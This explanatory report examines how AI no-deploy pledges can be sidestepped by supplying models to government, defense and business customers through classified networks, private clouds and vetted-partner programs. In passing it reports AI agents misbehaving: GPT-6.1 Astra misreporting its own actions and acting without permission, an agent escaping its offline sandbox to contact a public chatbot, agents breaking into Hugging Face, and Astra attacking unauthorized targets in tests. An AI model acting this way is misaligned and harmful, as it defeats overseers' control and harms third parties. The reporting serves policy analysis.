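# Pledges not to deploy an AI model, and the gap left by restricted deployment to government, defense and business customers

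## No-deploy pledges and the forms of access short of public release

A no-deploy pledge is a promise by a frontier developer (a company that trains some of the most capable AI models) not to deploy a given model, or any model above a stated level of capability. A developer can make the promise alone or with rivals. The idea drew attention in 2026, when OpenAI withheld a new model weeks before its planned launch because of the model's behavior in tests, and the heads of several developers said the industry should slow down.

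A developer can keep an AI model from the public and still supply it to an intelligence agency, a bank or a few dozen chosen firms. Most people use AI models through websites or apps open to anyone, so they may not realize that a model missing from those places can still be in use. Whether supplying a model this way breaks a pledge not to "deploy" it depends on how the parties worded the pledge and what they wanted it to achieve.

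### Models, weights and running a model

The AI models discussed here each consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that combines them with what a user types. Training, the process that sets the weights, is long and expensive. OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas to train GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it launched in September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Once training ends, the weights are files that a computer can copy like any others.

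Running the model, called inference, means loading its weights onto chips and computing an output from an input. Given a question, for example, the model produces text a small piece at a time. If the developer connects the model to tools such as a web browser or a command line and lets it take many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one, the industry calls the result an agent.

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run it, but most customers never receive them. They send requests over the internet to machines that the developer or a cloud company operates, so the developer can filter requests, keep records, close accounts and even withdraw the model the same day. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls. OpenAI postponed a downloadable model in July 2025 for this reason. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "once weights are out, they can't be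 pulled back", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*.

### The steps of access

A model usually passes through several stages between the end of training and public release. The weights may be identical at each stage, but the stages differ in who may send requests, what machines the model runs on, and how much filtering the developer applies.

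Internal deployment comes earliest. The developer's own staff and systems use the model, often to write code and run experiments. OpenAI treats this as a separate step with its own risks. Its *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model acts as its developers and users intend) that a model must pass before internal use begins. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the launch, has a separate section on internal deployment. A developer can also restrict its own staff's use of a model. In August 2026, a month before launch, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra and paused the internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

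A developer grants evaluation access to an outside body only so that it can test the model. The GPT-6 Astra system card lists alignment evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, a private testing group. Testers may get a version that is never released to customers. According to The Next Web's "GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests" (September 2026), AISI tested a pre-release Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and the model carried out an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, against 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's own test of a related tendency. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra exceeded its authorized target in 0% of cases, against 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. The two tests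 used different scenarios, so neither refutes the other, but AISI's test found behaviour that OpenAI's 0% figure did not reflect.

Restricted deployment is the stage that causes most of the trouble for pledges. Here the developer supplies the model for real use to selected outside customers, without public release. There are four main forms:

- On a **classified network**, a government runs the model on computers for secret information that have no connection to the public internet.
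- A **private instance** is a copy of the model that runs in a cloud for one customer only.
- With an **on-premises installation**, a copy runs on the customer's own machines.
- A **vetted-partner program** gives chosen organizations the model, or a less restricted version of it, before the public gets it or instead of the public, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

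These forms can overlap. A vetted partner may well get access through a private instance, and a classified network may run on government-owned machines.

Public release, or general availability, opens a model to anyone who signs up or pays. GPT-6 Astra reached it quickly. On September 3, OpenAI gave the model to "a limited set of organizations" and said that paying ChatGPT subscribers and developers who build on OpenAI's models would get it over the following days. Astra was in restricted deployment for that short interval, and few people would have thought the distinction important. It becomes important when restricted deployment lasts six months or never ends.

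### A company acting alone: GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was better at finishing long tasks without help but "didn't quite meet the bar". She said it sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done, and that it pushed ahead without asking for permission, at times turning to outside tools when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) also quotes her "bar" remark.

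The announcement cancelled an October debut in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* called this the "public release", which seems the right reading. Jain's statement to CNBC, carried by Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, also distinguished release to users from use inside the company. OpenAI wants its models to be safe internally too, Jain said, but "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". OpenAI planned to keep the base and train it further for later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*.

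The statements reported in the press covered release to users of two products. They did not bar OpenAI's staff from using GPT-6.1 Astra, an outside institute from testing it, or a selected customer from receiving it. There is no sign in the coverage that OpenAI supplied it to such a customer, and a model that oversteps its instructions would be a poor fit for a business such as a bank. Still, OpenAI had not said that nobody outside the company could use the model.

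OpenAI also temporarily restricted its own use of its most capable models, a separate measure from withholding GPT-6.1 Astra from ChatGPT and Codex users. On September 20 an agent in a training run got past the controls meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. Monitoring software flagged the behaviour after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models until it had further safeguards. OpenAI stated, and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported, that the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

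News outlets disagreed on how final the decision was. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters story, described OpenAI as "scrapping" the release, while The Siasat Daily's *Amid safety and security concerns, OpenAI delays latest model* described it as "delaying" the release. Both were partly right. OpenAI did not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October as scheduled, but it upgraded Sol, the cheaper model in the same family, to version 6.1 at its developer conference. In November, about seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to paying ChatGPT users and developers, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi*.

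This is the simplest kind of pledge, if it counts as one. OpenAI announced a decision but did not say how long it would last, made no promise about models of similar capability, and owed nothing to any other party. A company that acts alone can also decide how to interpret its own statement.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can instead promise to hold back only as long as its competitors do, or only as long as it can do so without losing its lead. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted a similar condition when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, according to Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026). Under the new policy, it will no longer pause development for lack of adequate safeguards if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. That condition applies to development, but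 a promise about deployment could include the same one.

A careful company may make its no-deploy pledge conditional on its rivals' restraint so that it does not lose the market to a careless one. Such a pledge works as intended only if the company knows what its rivals have deployed. Suppose company A pledges to hold a model back unless company B deploys a comparable one. If B quietly supplies its model to an intelligence agency, A has no way to know that its condition has been met, and it keeps holding back while B gains customers. If A wrongly suspects B of doing so, it may release its own model even though B has deployed nothing.

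Rivals also do not see the same danger at the same time. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work on its models days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the difference could put the two companies on separate release timelines while both prepared for stock-market listings. If each company had promised to hold back only if the other did, neither would have had to stop that month.

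### Agreements between rivals, and the 2026 calls to slow down

In a mutual pledge, two or more developers make a commitment to each other. They need a shared definition of deployment because a breach by one harms the others. No such agreement between frontier developers appears to exist as of December 2026. There are calls and partial commitments, but most are about how fast companies build models.

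Those calls ran through the second half of 2026, from the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* to the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on September 12. CNA said the essay called for slowing the development of frontier models so that safety measures could keep pace. According to an ANI report of September 2026, "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...", the essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed with the essay and said that OpenAI would match that commitment. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier models, endorsed the essay.

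None of the three steps is a ban on deployment. Industry coordination on pace could eventually include one, but a shared wish to go slower does not settle which models the companies would withhold or from whom. The companies' other statements leave the same questions open. News' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as urging the industry to slow development and saying they would temper their own internal progress.

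The closest thing to a joint commitment is a voluntary accord that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed at a White House meeting on September 29. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development" (September 2026). A company could meet all of these terms and still sell its newest model.

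A company can slow development or withhold deployment without doing the other. One that trains no new models for six months may still sell its existing ones to everybody. Another may sell nothing new while its laboratory runs at full speed, which widens the gap between what the company can do and what the public knows about. Competition also continued while the calls went out. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same day that OpenAI announced it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

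### What a pledge is for

People want no-deploy pledges for at least three reasons, and a restricted deployment can satisfy one of them while defeating another.

One aim of a no-deploy pledge is to prevent misuse. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with suitable tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to attack secure systems without a person guiding each step. Public release would make such a model available to any paying customer, except for uses that filters block. Supplying it to fifty carefully chosen firms gives far fewer people access, and some of those firms may use it to repair flaws before attackers find them. For preventing misuse, restricted deployment can therefore look like a good substitute for not deploying the model at all, provided that the customers are trustworthy and guard their access well. An intelligence agency is a harder case, because attacking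 other people's systems may be part of its job.

Pledges can also aim to prevent harm from the model's own actions, whatever its user intends. OpenAI worried about this kind of harm with GPT-6.1 Astra. Choosing customers carefully helps much less here, because an honest bank clerk can start an agent that then exceeds its instructions. Even keeping the model in-house may not be enough. In July 2026, during an internal test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A pledge against public release would not have prevented that. Wider deployment still creates more opportunities for such harm and puts agents in reach of many more people's accounts and files.

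The third aim is to ease the race between developers. Each company fears losing customers and money if it is cautious, so it releases sooner than it would like. If they all wait, none loses customers to the others by waiting. A model's danger hardly matters to this aim, which depends on whether one developer gains while the others wait. A contract with an intelligence agency may be safe and still bring B revenue, experience and a customer that A will find hard to win back. Internal use can also give B an advantage if its staff use the new model to build the next one.

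### Two companies and five cases

Suppose that companies A and B agree not to deploy any model above an agreed capability for six months. To keep the question clean, suppose also that they agree on how to measure capability, and that B has a model which is over the line. B never offers it to the public. During the six months, however, B does the following:

1. It supplies the model to an intelligence agency on a classified network.
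2. It runs the model for a bank on the bank's own machines.
3. It gives 50 vetted firms access.
4. It lets a government institute test the model.
5. It uses the model among its own staff.

Cases 1 to 3 are restricted deployment, case 4 is evaluation access and case 5 is internal deployment. If the agreement bars only public release, as OpenAI's announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra did, B has kept its word in all five cases. A would probably still feel cheated, especially over the 50 firms, which might include customers A had hoped to sign. If the agreement bars any use outside the developer, cases 1 to 4 are breaches. These include the contracts A objects to, but also the government test, which A may well have wanted B to allow. An agreement that barred all use except testing would also prohibit case 5, but engineers at both companies would then have to do their daily work with older models than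 the ones on their own servers.

The parties could also agree to ban "real use by anyone outside the company", which would forbid the first three cases and permit the last two. This fits the terms used here most closely, and is probably what most people would mean by not deploying a model. But it would let B's staff use the model for six months, and the intelligence agency would have to wait as long as the bank. Governments may not accept that wait, and A may not be able to tell whether B has kept the model from the agency.

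## Models on classified networks, in private clouds and on customers' own machines

Whether A can tell that B has kept its model from the agency depends partly on how much B itself would know. Once a copy is on a classified network, the developer may no longer be able to read prompts or withdraw the model, both of which it can do with a service it runs itself. The best public evidence on this comes from Anthropic's March 2026 lawsuit against the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

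### Approval of the hosting

A US agency needs government-approved hosting for the kind of data its staff will type into the model. For unclassified work, approval usually comes through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP. Assessors examine a cloud service once, and other agencies can then rely on their findings. FedRAMP grades services as low, moderate or high by how much damage a breach could do. FedRAMP High covers data whose loss could cause severe or catastrophic harm, such as police and emergency-service records.

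The Defense Department uses its own scale of impact levels. Impact Level 4 (IL4) covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. IL5 covers the more sensitive part of that information, along with unclassified national security systems. IL6 covers information classified up to Secret. Top Secret work takes place on separate networks outside the scale.

The government authorized Claude for FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 work in June 2025, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government had also vetted the company for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. A newcomer would probably have to wait about as long before it could supply a classified network. A developer that already has the clearance and approved hosting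 can move faster, since it only has to deliver a new model and get it through testing.

These approvals apply more to the hosting than to the model. Anthropic explains on its product page *Claude for government*, current in November 2026, that FedRAMP and the impact levels certify cloud services, and that a model is a software component inside one. Claude for Government, an application that Anthropic sells to public agencies, therefore appears in the FedRAMP listings under Palantir, the data-analysis company whose platform it runs on. Amazon also authorizes each model separately in its cloud region for government customers.

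FedRAMP's assessors check whether data could leak, not whether the model could help an attacker or overstep its instructions. A high FedRAMP authorization therefore doesn't show that a model is below the capability threshold in a pledge.

Anthropic's page also lists Claude as available in Amazon's Secret region, which meets IL6, and in Amazon's Top Secret regions. The company's special government models run only in classified settings. The ordinary service that Anthropic sells directly to software developers has no FedRAMP authorization.

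### Delivery, testing and replacement

Classified networks are cut off from the internet, so staff typically carry a model's weights across on an approved drive or send them through a closely controlled transfer system. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's role in the Pentagon's case was "limited to providing the model" to the department or to a main contractor. Cloud companies and contractors operate the machines.

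Before anyone uses a new Claude model for real work, the cloud companies and the department test it. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to the department's feedback and requests.

This step complicates a pledge that permits evaluation access, because a customer's acceptance test and an independent safety test can look much the same from outside. In both cases, an outside body has the model only to examine it. But after the acceptance test, the model is already on the customer's network. B could complete every stage of a classified deployment except the last, in which agency staff begin to use the model, and call all of it testing.

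Anthropic cannot patch a Claude model the way conventional software is patched. It has to train a complete replacement, which then goes through its own round of tests. Between replacements, the deployed model does not change or degrade by itself, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down.

An agency with its own copy of a model can keep using it for as long as it likes. Suppose B delivers a model in December, then agrees with A in January that neither will deploy anything so capable for six months. B has no technical means of taking back the December copy. Unless the agreement covers copies already in place, the agency will have the model throughout the six months without B breaking its promise.

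The developer receives very little usage data. The commercial version of Claude has three kinds of protection: training that makes the model more likely to follow human intentions, monitoring software that detects and sometimes interrupts harmful use, and a usage policy that customers accept. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a much weaker monitor. It gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores. The usage policy is still a contract term, but Anthropic has no technical way to enforce it.

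### The Anthropic–Pentagon dispute as evidence

Details about Claude Gov became public because Anthropic and the Defense Department fell out over Anthropic's usage policy. In fall 2025 they began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform for AI tools. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to include a similar term in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

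On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that might, for example, sabotage national security systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote the four-page justification. He claimed that Anthropic could try to disable Claude, or change its behavior, during a military operation.

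Anthropic disputed Michael's claim, which would have meant that developers had a good deal of control over their models on classified networks. In a sworn statement, which the court calls the Ramasamy declaration, the company said it could not see, change or stop a deployed model. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that the company had also told a federal appeals court that it had no "kill switch" and that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

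Anthropic had an obvious motive to describe itself as powerless, so its own statement is weak evidence by itself. The government's conduct is better evidence. The Pentagon controlled the networks and had every reason to produce a log or technical document showing Anthropic accessing them, but it produced none. In a March 17 declaration, Michael still called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the department's use of Claude. His second declaration, a week later, dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. Government lawyers later wrote that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". By August 27, when the court ruled, nobody disputed that Anthropic had no access.

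These facts concern one developer and one department, but they may well apply to others, because the government conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than any other "black box" model. Still, another developer could negotiate more control. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon that reportedly included an agreed "safety layer". Anthropic's Dario Amodei dismissed the layer as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later published. He was criticizing a rival on the day Anthropic lost a customer, and the court had no reason to examine how OpenAI's layer worked.

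A developer that cannot see prompts may still learn how its model is used. One of Michael's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a particular military operation. He based this on a remark the executive made to a software vendor that supports the department's operations. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the use. The incident suggests that people at Anthropic could learn about at least one sensitive use by talking to contractors, without any data coming back from the network. If B ever had to tell A what it had supplied, much of what B knew might come from informal contacts like this.

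### What the developer can still influence

Once real-time access was no longer at issue, the government argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model, one with unwanted behavior trained into it. The district court rejected this as grounds for the designation because many defense suppliers could hide something in an update. It ruled for Anthropic on most of the company's claims.

On September 25 an appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a different statute, upholding a separate designation of Anthropic by two to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in the district court case requires an "adversary", whereas the one before the appeals court covers any person who might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training restrictions into Claude fits that description, whatever the motive. Judge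 Gregory Katsas wrote that the issue was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the words around "manipulate" limit it to hostile or deceptive acts.

Both cases are still open. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case there, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed as open in mid-November. The government's appeal in the California case was also pending in October (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

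The rulings disagree about the law but are consistent with the same technical facts. A developer shapes the model during training but can't control it after delivery. Whatever the developer has trained into the model, including a tendency to refuse certain requests, is delivered with the weights. A developer that wanted to respect a pledge and still serve an agency could therefore deliver a model with weaker abilities, for example in attacking computer systems, but could not deliver the full model and expect to supervise it afterwards.

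The appeals ruling may also discourage developers from keeping any means of withdrawing their models. The lawyers at National Law Review think the government could now label an ordinary software supplier a risk because it can push updates or cut off a customer who does not pay. That is their interpretation of a ruling on a different issue, and no agency appears to have gone that far, but a cautious company selling to the Pentagon would notice the possibility. The partners to a pledge would want each developer to be able to recall its model, while the Pentagon has reason to object to a supplier with that ability.

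The orders of February 27 also give some idea of how long removal takes when the customer wants it. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, said it would immediately suspend Anthropic's models on its shared AI platform. The government's personnel office blocked access at once, but the Defense Department gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. Anthropic had already offered to keep its models available to the military for as long as a handover to another provider took. A court halted the directives on March 26, before the 180 days were up. By November, after the appeals ruling, the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of defense contracts and subcontracts, according to Anthropic.

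### Custody in four arrangements

Developers keep more control in most restricted deployments than they do on a classified network. The table compares four arrangements. In a shared cloud service, many customers send requests to the same machines, as they do with an ordinary AI website. The entries describe the usual case, and a contract can change most of them.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who sees the prompts | Who can withdraw the model | Who outside knows it exists |
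|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cloud service | The developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | The customer and the company that runs the service | The developer, often the same day, or the cloud company | Everyone, if anyone can sign up |
| Private instance | The cloud company | The customer, and under some contracts the cloud company's monitoring staff | The cloud company; the developer only through its contract with that company | Few people need to know about the customer, though the model is often public |
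| Classified network | The government, or a contractor or cloud company working for it | Government users and cleared operators | The government; the developer can only refuse to supply a new version | Cleared officials and contractors, until somebody announces it |
| On-premises installation | The customer, sometimes in encrypted form | The customer | The customer; the developer can let a license lapse | Possibly nobody except the customer and the developer |

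The developer keeps full control only where it runs the service itself. If a cloud company hosts the model, the developer can still instruct that company. On a classified network, the customer may refuse its instructions, and under an on-premises contract the developer may have only a legal claim.

The table also doesn't show that the final customer may not be the developer's customer. Claude reached the Defense Department through partner platforms, and Michael's memo refers to terms of service in a contract with the department's main contractor. Agencies can also buy Claude from Carahsoft, a reseller. Those that use it through Amazon or Google are billed by the cloud company.

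In the example of the two companies, B could truthfully tell A that it had no contract with any intelligence agency, because its contract was with a cloud company that had one. A developer that makes a pledge about its "customers" would need to state whether they include its partners' customers.

### Claude Gov

Claude Gov is the clearest known case of a model family made for closed networks. Anthropic announced it in June 2025, describing the models as "built exclusively for U.S. national security customers". It said that agencies at the highest level of national security were already using them, and that only people working in classified environments had access.

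According to the court record, US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department had used Claude Gov since March 2025. The department therefore had the Claude Gov models for about three months before Anthropic announced them to the public. Nothing suggests that Anthropic broke a promise by waiting, but the delay shows that a large customer can use an unannounced model for months, and that outsiders find out when the developer chooses to tell them.

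Press reports on the announcement focused on one feature, that the models, in Anthropic's words, "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Developers train ordinary commercial models to decline some requests, which can get in the way of lawful government work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government so that the agency could use it. An intelligence analyst who handles secret files all day would probably run into such refusals more often.

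Anthropic also lists other improvements, including better handling of languages and dialects that matter to national security and better interpretation of cybersecurity data. It says the models went through the same safety testing as its other Claude models, but the announcement contains no results. The statement also does not establish whether the government version could do harmful things that the public version would refuse to do.

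### The exceptions to Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic's rules for government customers are partly public. In *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (March 16, 2026), Anthropic writes that it may tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately address the possible harms. The page gives one example, in which carefully selected agencies may use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence. The bans on disinformation campaigns, weapons design, censorship, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations remain.

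Anthropic decides which agencies qualify by considering how well the model suits the task, what the agency may legally do, how willing the agency is to keep talking to Anthropic, the safeguards against misuse, and how much democratic oversight the agency is under. The page does not provide for outside review of these decisions.

The exceptions apply "at this time" only to models at AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2. Anthropic uses these levels to set how much protection a model needs. ASL-3 requires stricter measures to prevent theft of the model's weights and to keep the model from helping with weapons that could kill many people. The company first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Taken literally, the limit would exclude Anthropic's strongest models from the looser terms.

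It is unclear whether the limit describes what Anthropic agreed with the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, by January 2026 the terms for the department's platform partners allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. Two months later, the public page gave foreign intelligence analysis as its only example and still banned malicious cyber operations.

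The two may be compatible. A lawful military hack may count as "offensive" without being "malicious", and Anthropic may have treated its defense contracts as separate from the policy on the page. The page still contained the ASL-2 limit at the start of June 2026. Public documents do not show whether Anthropic has kept the limit since then, or whether it ever applied to Claude Gov.

In any case, the limit controls only which models an agency may use on looser terms. It does not stop Anthropic from supplying a stronger model on ordinary terms, so it would not replace a no-deploy pledge. By April 2026, news reports said the National Security Agency, which collects foreign communications for the US government, was starting to use Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic was then giving only to selected organizations.

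### Other government installations

OpenAI's models reached a government supercomputer before Anthropic announced Claude Gov. In January 2025 OpenAI said it would put o1, or another model from the same series, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three main US nuclear weapons laboratories, were to share the machine. Los Alamos later moved it to a classified network, so the project combined two of the arrangements in the table, with the model running on the customer's own hardware and inside a classified network. OpenAI was already selling o1 to the public when it made the announcement.

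Microsoft had done something similar in 2024, when it gave US intelligence agencies GPT-4 in a cloud with no internet connection. The public had been using GPT-4 since March 2023. In both cases the agencies received a model that rivals could already buy and study, but the public could not see how the agencies used it.

The Pentagon meanwhile contracted with several AI developers. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, won awards with the same ceiling that summer. Hegseth used this competition against Anthropic at a meeting on February 24, 2026, when he told the company that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department.

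A no-deploy pledge between rivals would meet the same pressure. If A and B both promised to keep a model from the Pentagon, the department could turn to C or threaten to compel one of them. Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defense, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. He didn't carry out the threat. But a developer can keep such a pledge only if its government allows it, so A would have reason to ask B what happens to their agreement if the government orders one of them to supply the model.

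### Private instances and no-retention contracts

Businesses mostly use AI models through cloud companies. Amazon sells access to several developers' models through Bedrock, Microsoft offers OpenAI's models through Azure, and Google sells its own Gemini models alongside some from other companies, including Claude. In their marketing, "private" often means only that each customer's prompts are kept separate, while many customers share one copy of the model.

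One common way to get a true private instance is fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on its own data. For this, Amazon makes a copy of the original model that only that customer can use. Large customers can also reserve computing capacity so that other users do not slow them down, but this does not necessarily give them their own copy of the model.

When a model runs on another company's cloud, its developer is separated from the prompts, much as it is on a classified network. Amazon explains in its Bedrock documentation that it runs the models developers deliver in accounts those developers cannot enter. The developers do not see customers' prompts or the models' answers, though terms may differ for particular models. Microsoft gives similar assurances about the OpenAI models on Azure. Gemini on Google's cloud has no such separation, because Google is both the developer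 and the cloud company.

Which company operates a Claude service can matter more than which company bills for it. Two organizations could both say that they "use Claude on Amazon" when Anthropic operates one service and Amazon operates the other. Amazon's online marketplace sells Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's product for large organizations, and Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs and Amazon bills for. Neither has FedRAMP authorization. An agency that needs it has to use Claude for Government or a version that Amazon runs in an authorized region.

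OpenAI and Anthropic have usually kept business customers' prompts and answers for up to 30 days so that staff can investigate misuse. They also offer approved customers zero data retention, under which they do not store prompts and answers after processing them, though Anthropic still keeps the results of its automatic safety checks. Prompts pass through the developer's machines, so the developer can block a harmful request as it arrives, but afterwards it has few records of what the customer did.

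Company A might still be able to trace a private deployment. The cloud company charges by the amount of text the model processes, so it keeps records of how much each customer used even when no one keeps the text. Those records would show that a bank was using B's model heavily. But they would be held by a cloud company that had promised A nothing, and the bank would probably regard them as confidential.

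### On-premises and disconnected versions

Some customers will not send their data to any outside cloud and want the model installed on their own premises. Cohere, in Canada, and Mistral, in France, advertise this option. The largest US developers have been more reluctant to offer it, probably because a copy of a model on someone else's hardware is easier to steal.

In 2025 Google began selling Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, a set of machines that sits in the customer's own building. One version runs with no connection to Google or the internet. Google has paired the system with chips that keep data encrypted while they process it, a technique called confidential computing. This is meant to keep the customer's prompts secret, but it can also prevent the customer from copying the weights, so that the customer can run the model without having its files in usable form.

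Even with that protection, Google could not remotely turn off a disconnected machine. It could give the software a license that expires unless the customer brings in a new key, or it could decline to deliver later versions. Short licenses would suit a no-deploy pledge, because a developer that joined one could let existing copies expire. But a hospital or army unit that depends on the model would hardly welcome a supplier that could do that.

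### Models with no public counterpart

The hardest case for a pledge is a model available only on classified networks, in private clouds or on customers' own machines. GPT-4 and o1 are not examples, since anyone could buy them. Neither are most models in private instances, which come from the same catalog offered to every business customer. No confirmed case has surfaced of a frontier developer using an ordinary private-cloud contract to sell a bank a model more capable than anything it offers the public.

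Claude Gov is, at least in part, a model without a public counterpart. Anthropic has never sold this version to the public, and for three months the public did not know it existed. But it belongs to the Claude family, and Anthropic has not claimed that it is more intelligent in general than the commercial models of its time. A bank that fine-tunes a model also ends up with weights that nobody else has, so a pledge against every model without a public counterpart would ban many harmless variants like the bank's.

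Counting only general ability has the opposite fault, since it would probably miss Claude Gov. A model that refuses less can give its user things that an equally able public model withholds. In the government tests of GPT-6 Astra mentioned earlier, the testers used the model with OpenAI's cyber filters off, which the public never gets. If A and B measured capability only on the versions they sell to everyone, B could supply an agency with a version that does more and still be under the threshold. A and B would have to test the version the customer receives, and once it is on a classified network, they would need the customer's permission to do so.

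## Early-access programs and vetted partners

A model in a vetted-partner program normally stays on machines that the developer or a cloud company runs, unlike a model on a classified network. Each partner has only an account, which the developer can close. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all ran such programs for models that were unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to attack them. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a strategy the developers are converging on, because it lets them control these models and still sell them.

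The steps are much the same at each company. The developer invites organizations or takes applications, checks who they are, and sets terms for the accounts. It then relaxes some of the filters that would stop the public from, for example, getting the model to write an attack program. More organizations join in later rounds. Public release may follow, usually with the filters on. In 2026 the wait for public release ranged from a few days to thirteen days, and one company has never released the less restricted version to the public.

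### Project Glasswing

That company, Anthropic, launched Project Glasswing on April 7 to give selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected attackers to have comparable models soon and wanted defenders to fix their systems first.

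The announcement named 11 outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them there. It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. They could use the model through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

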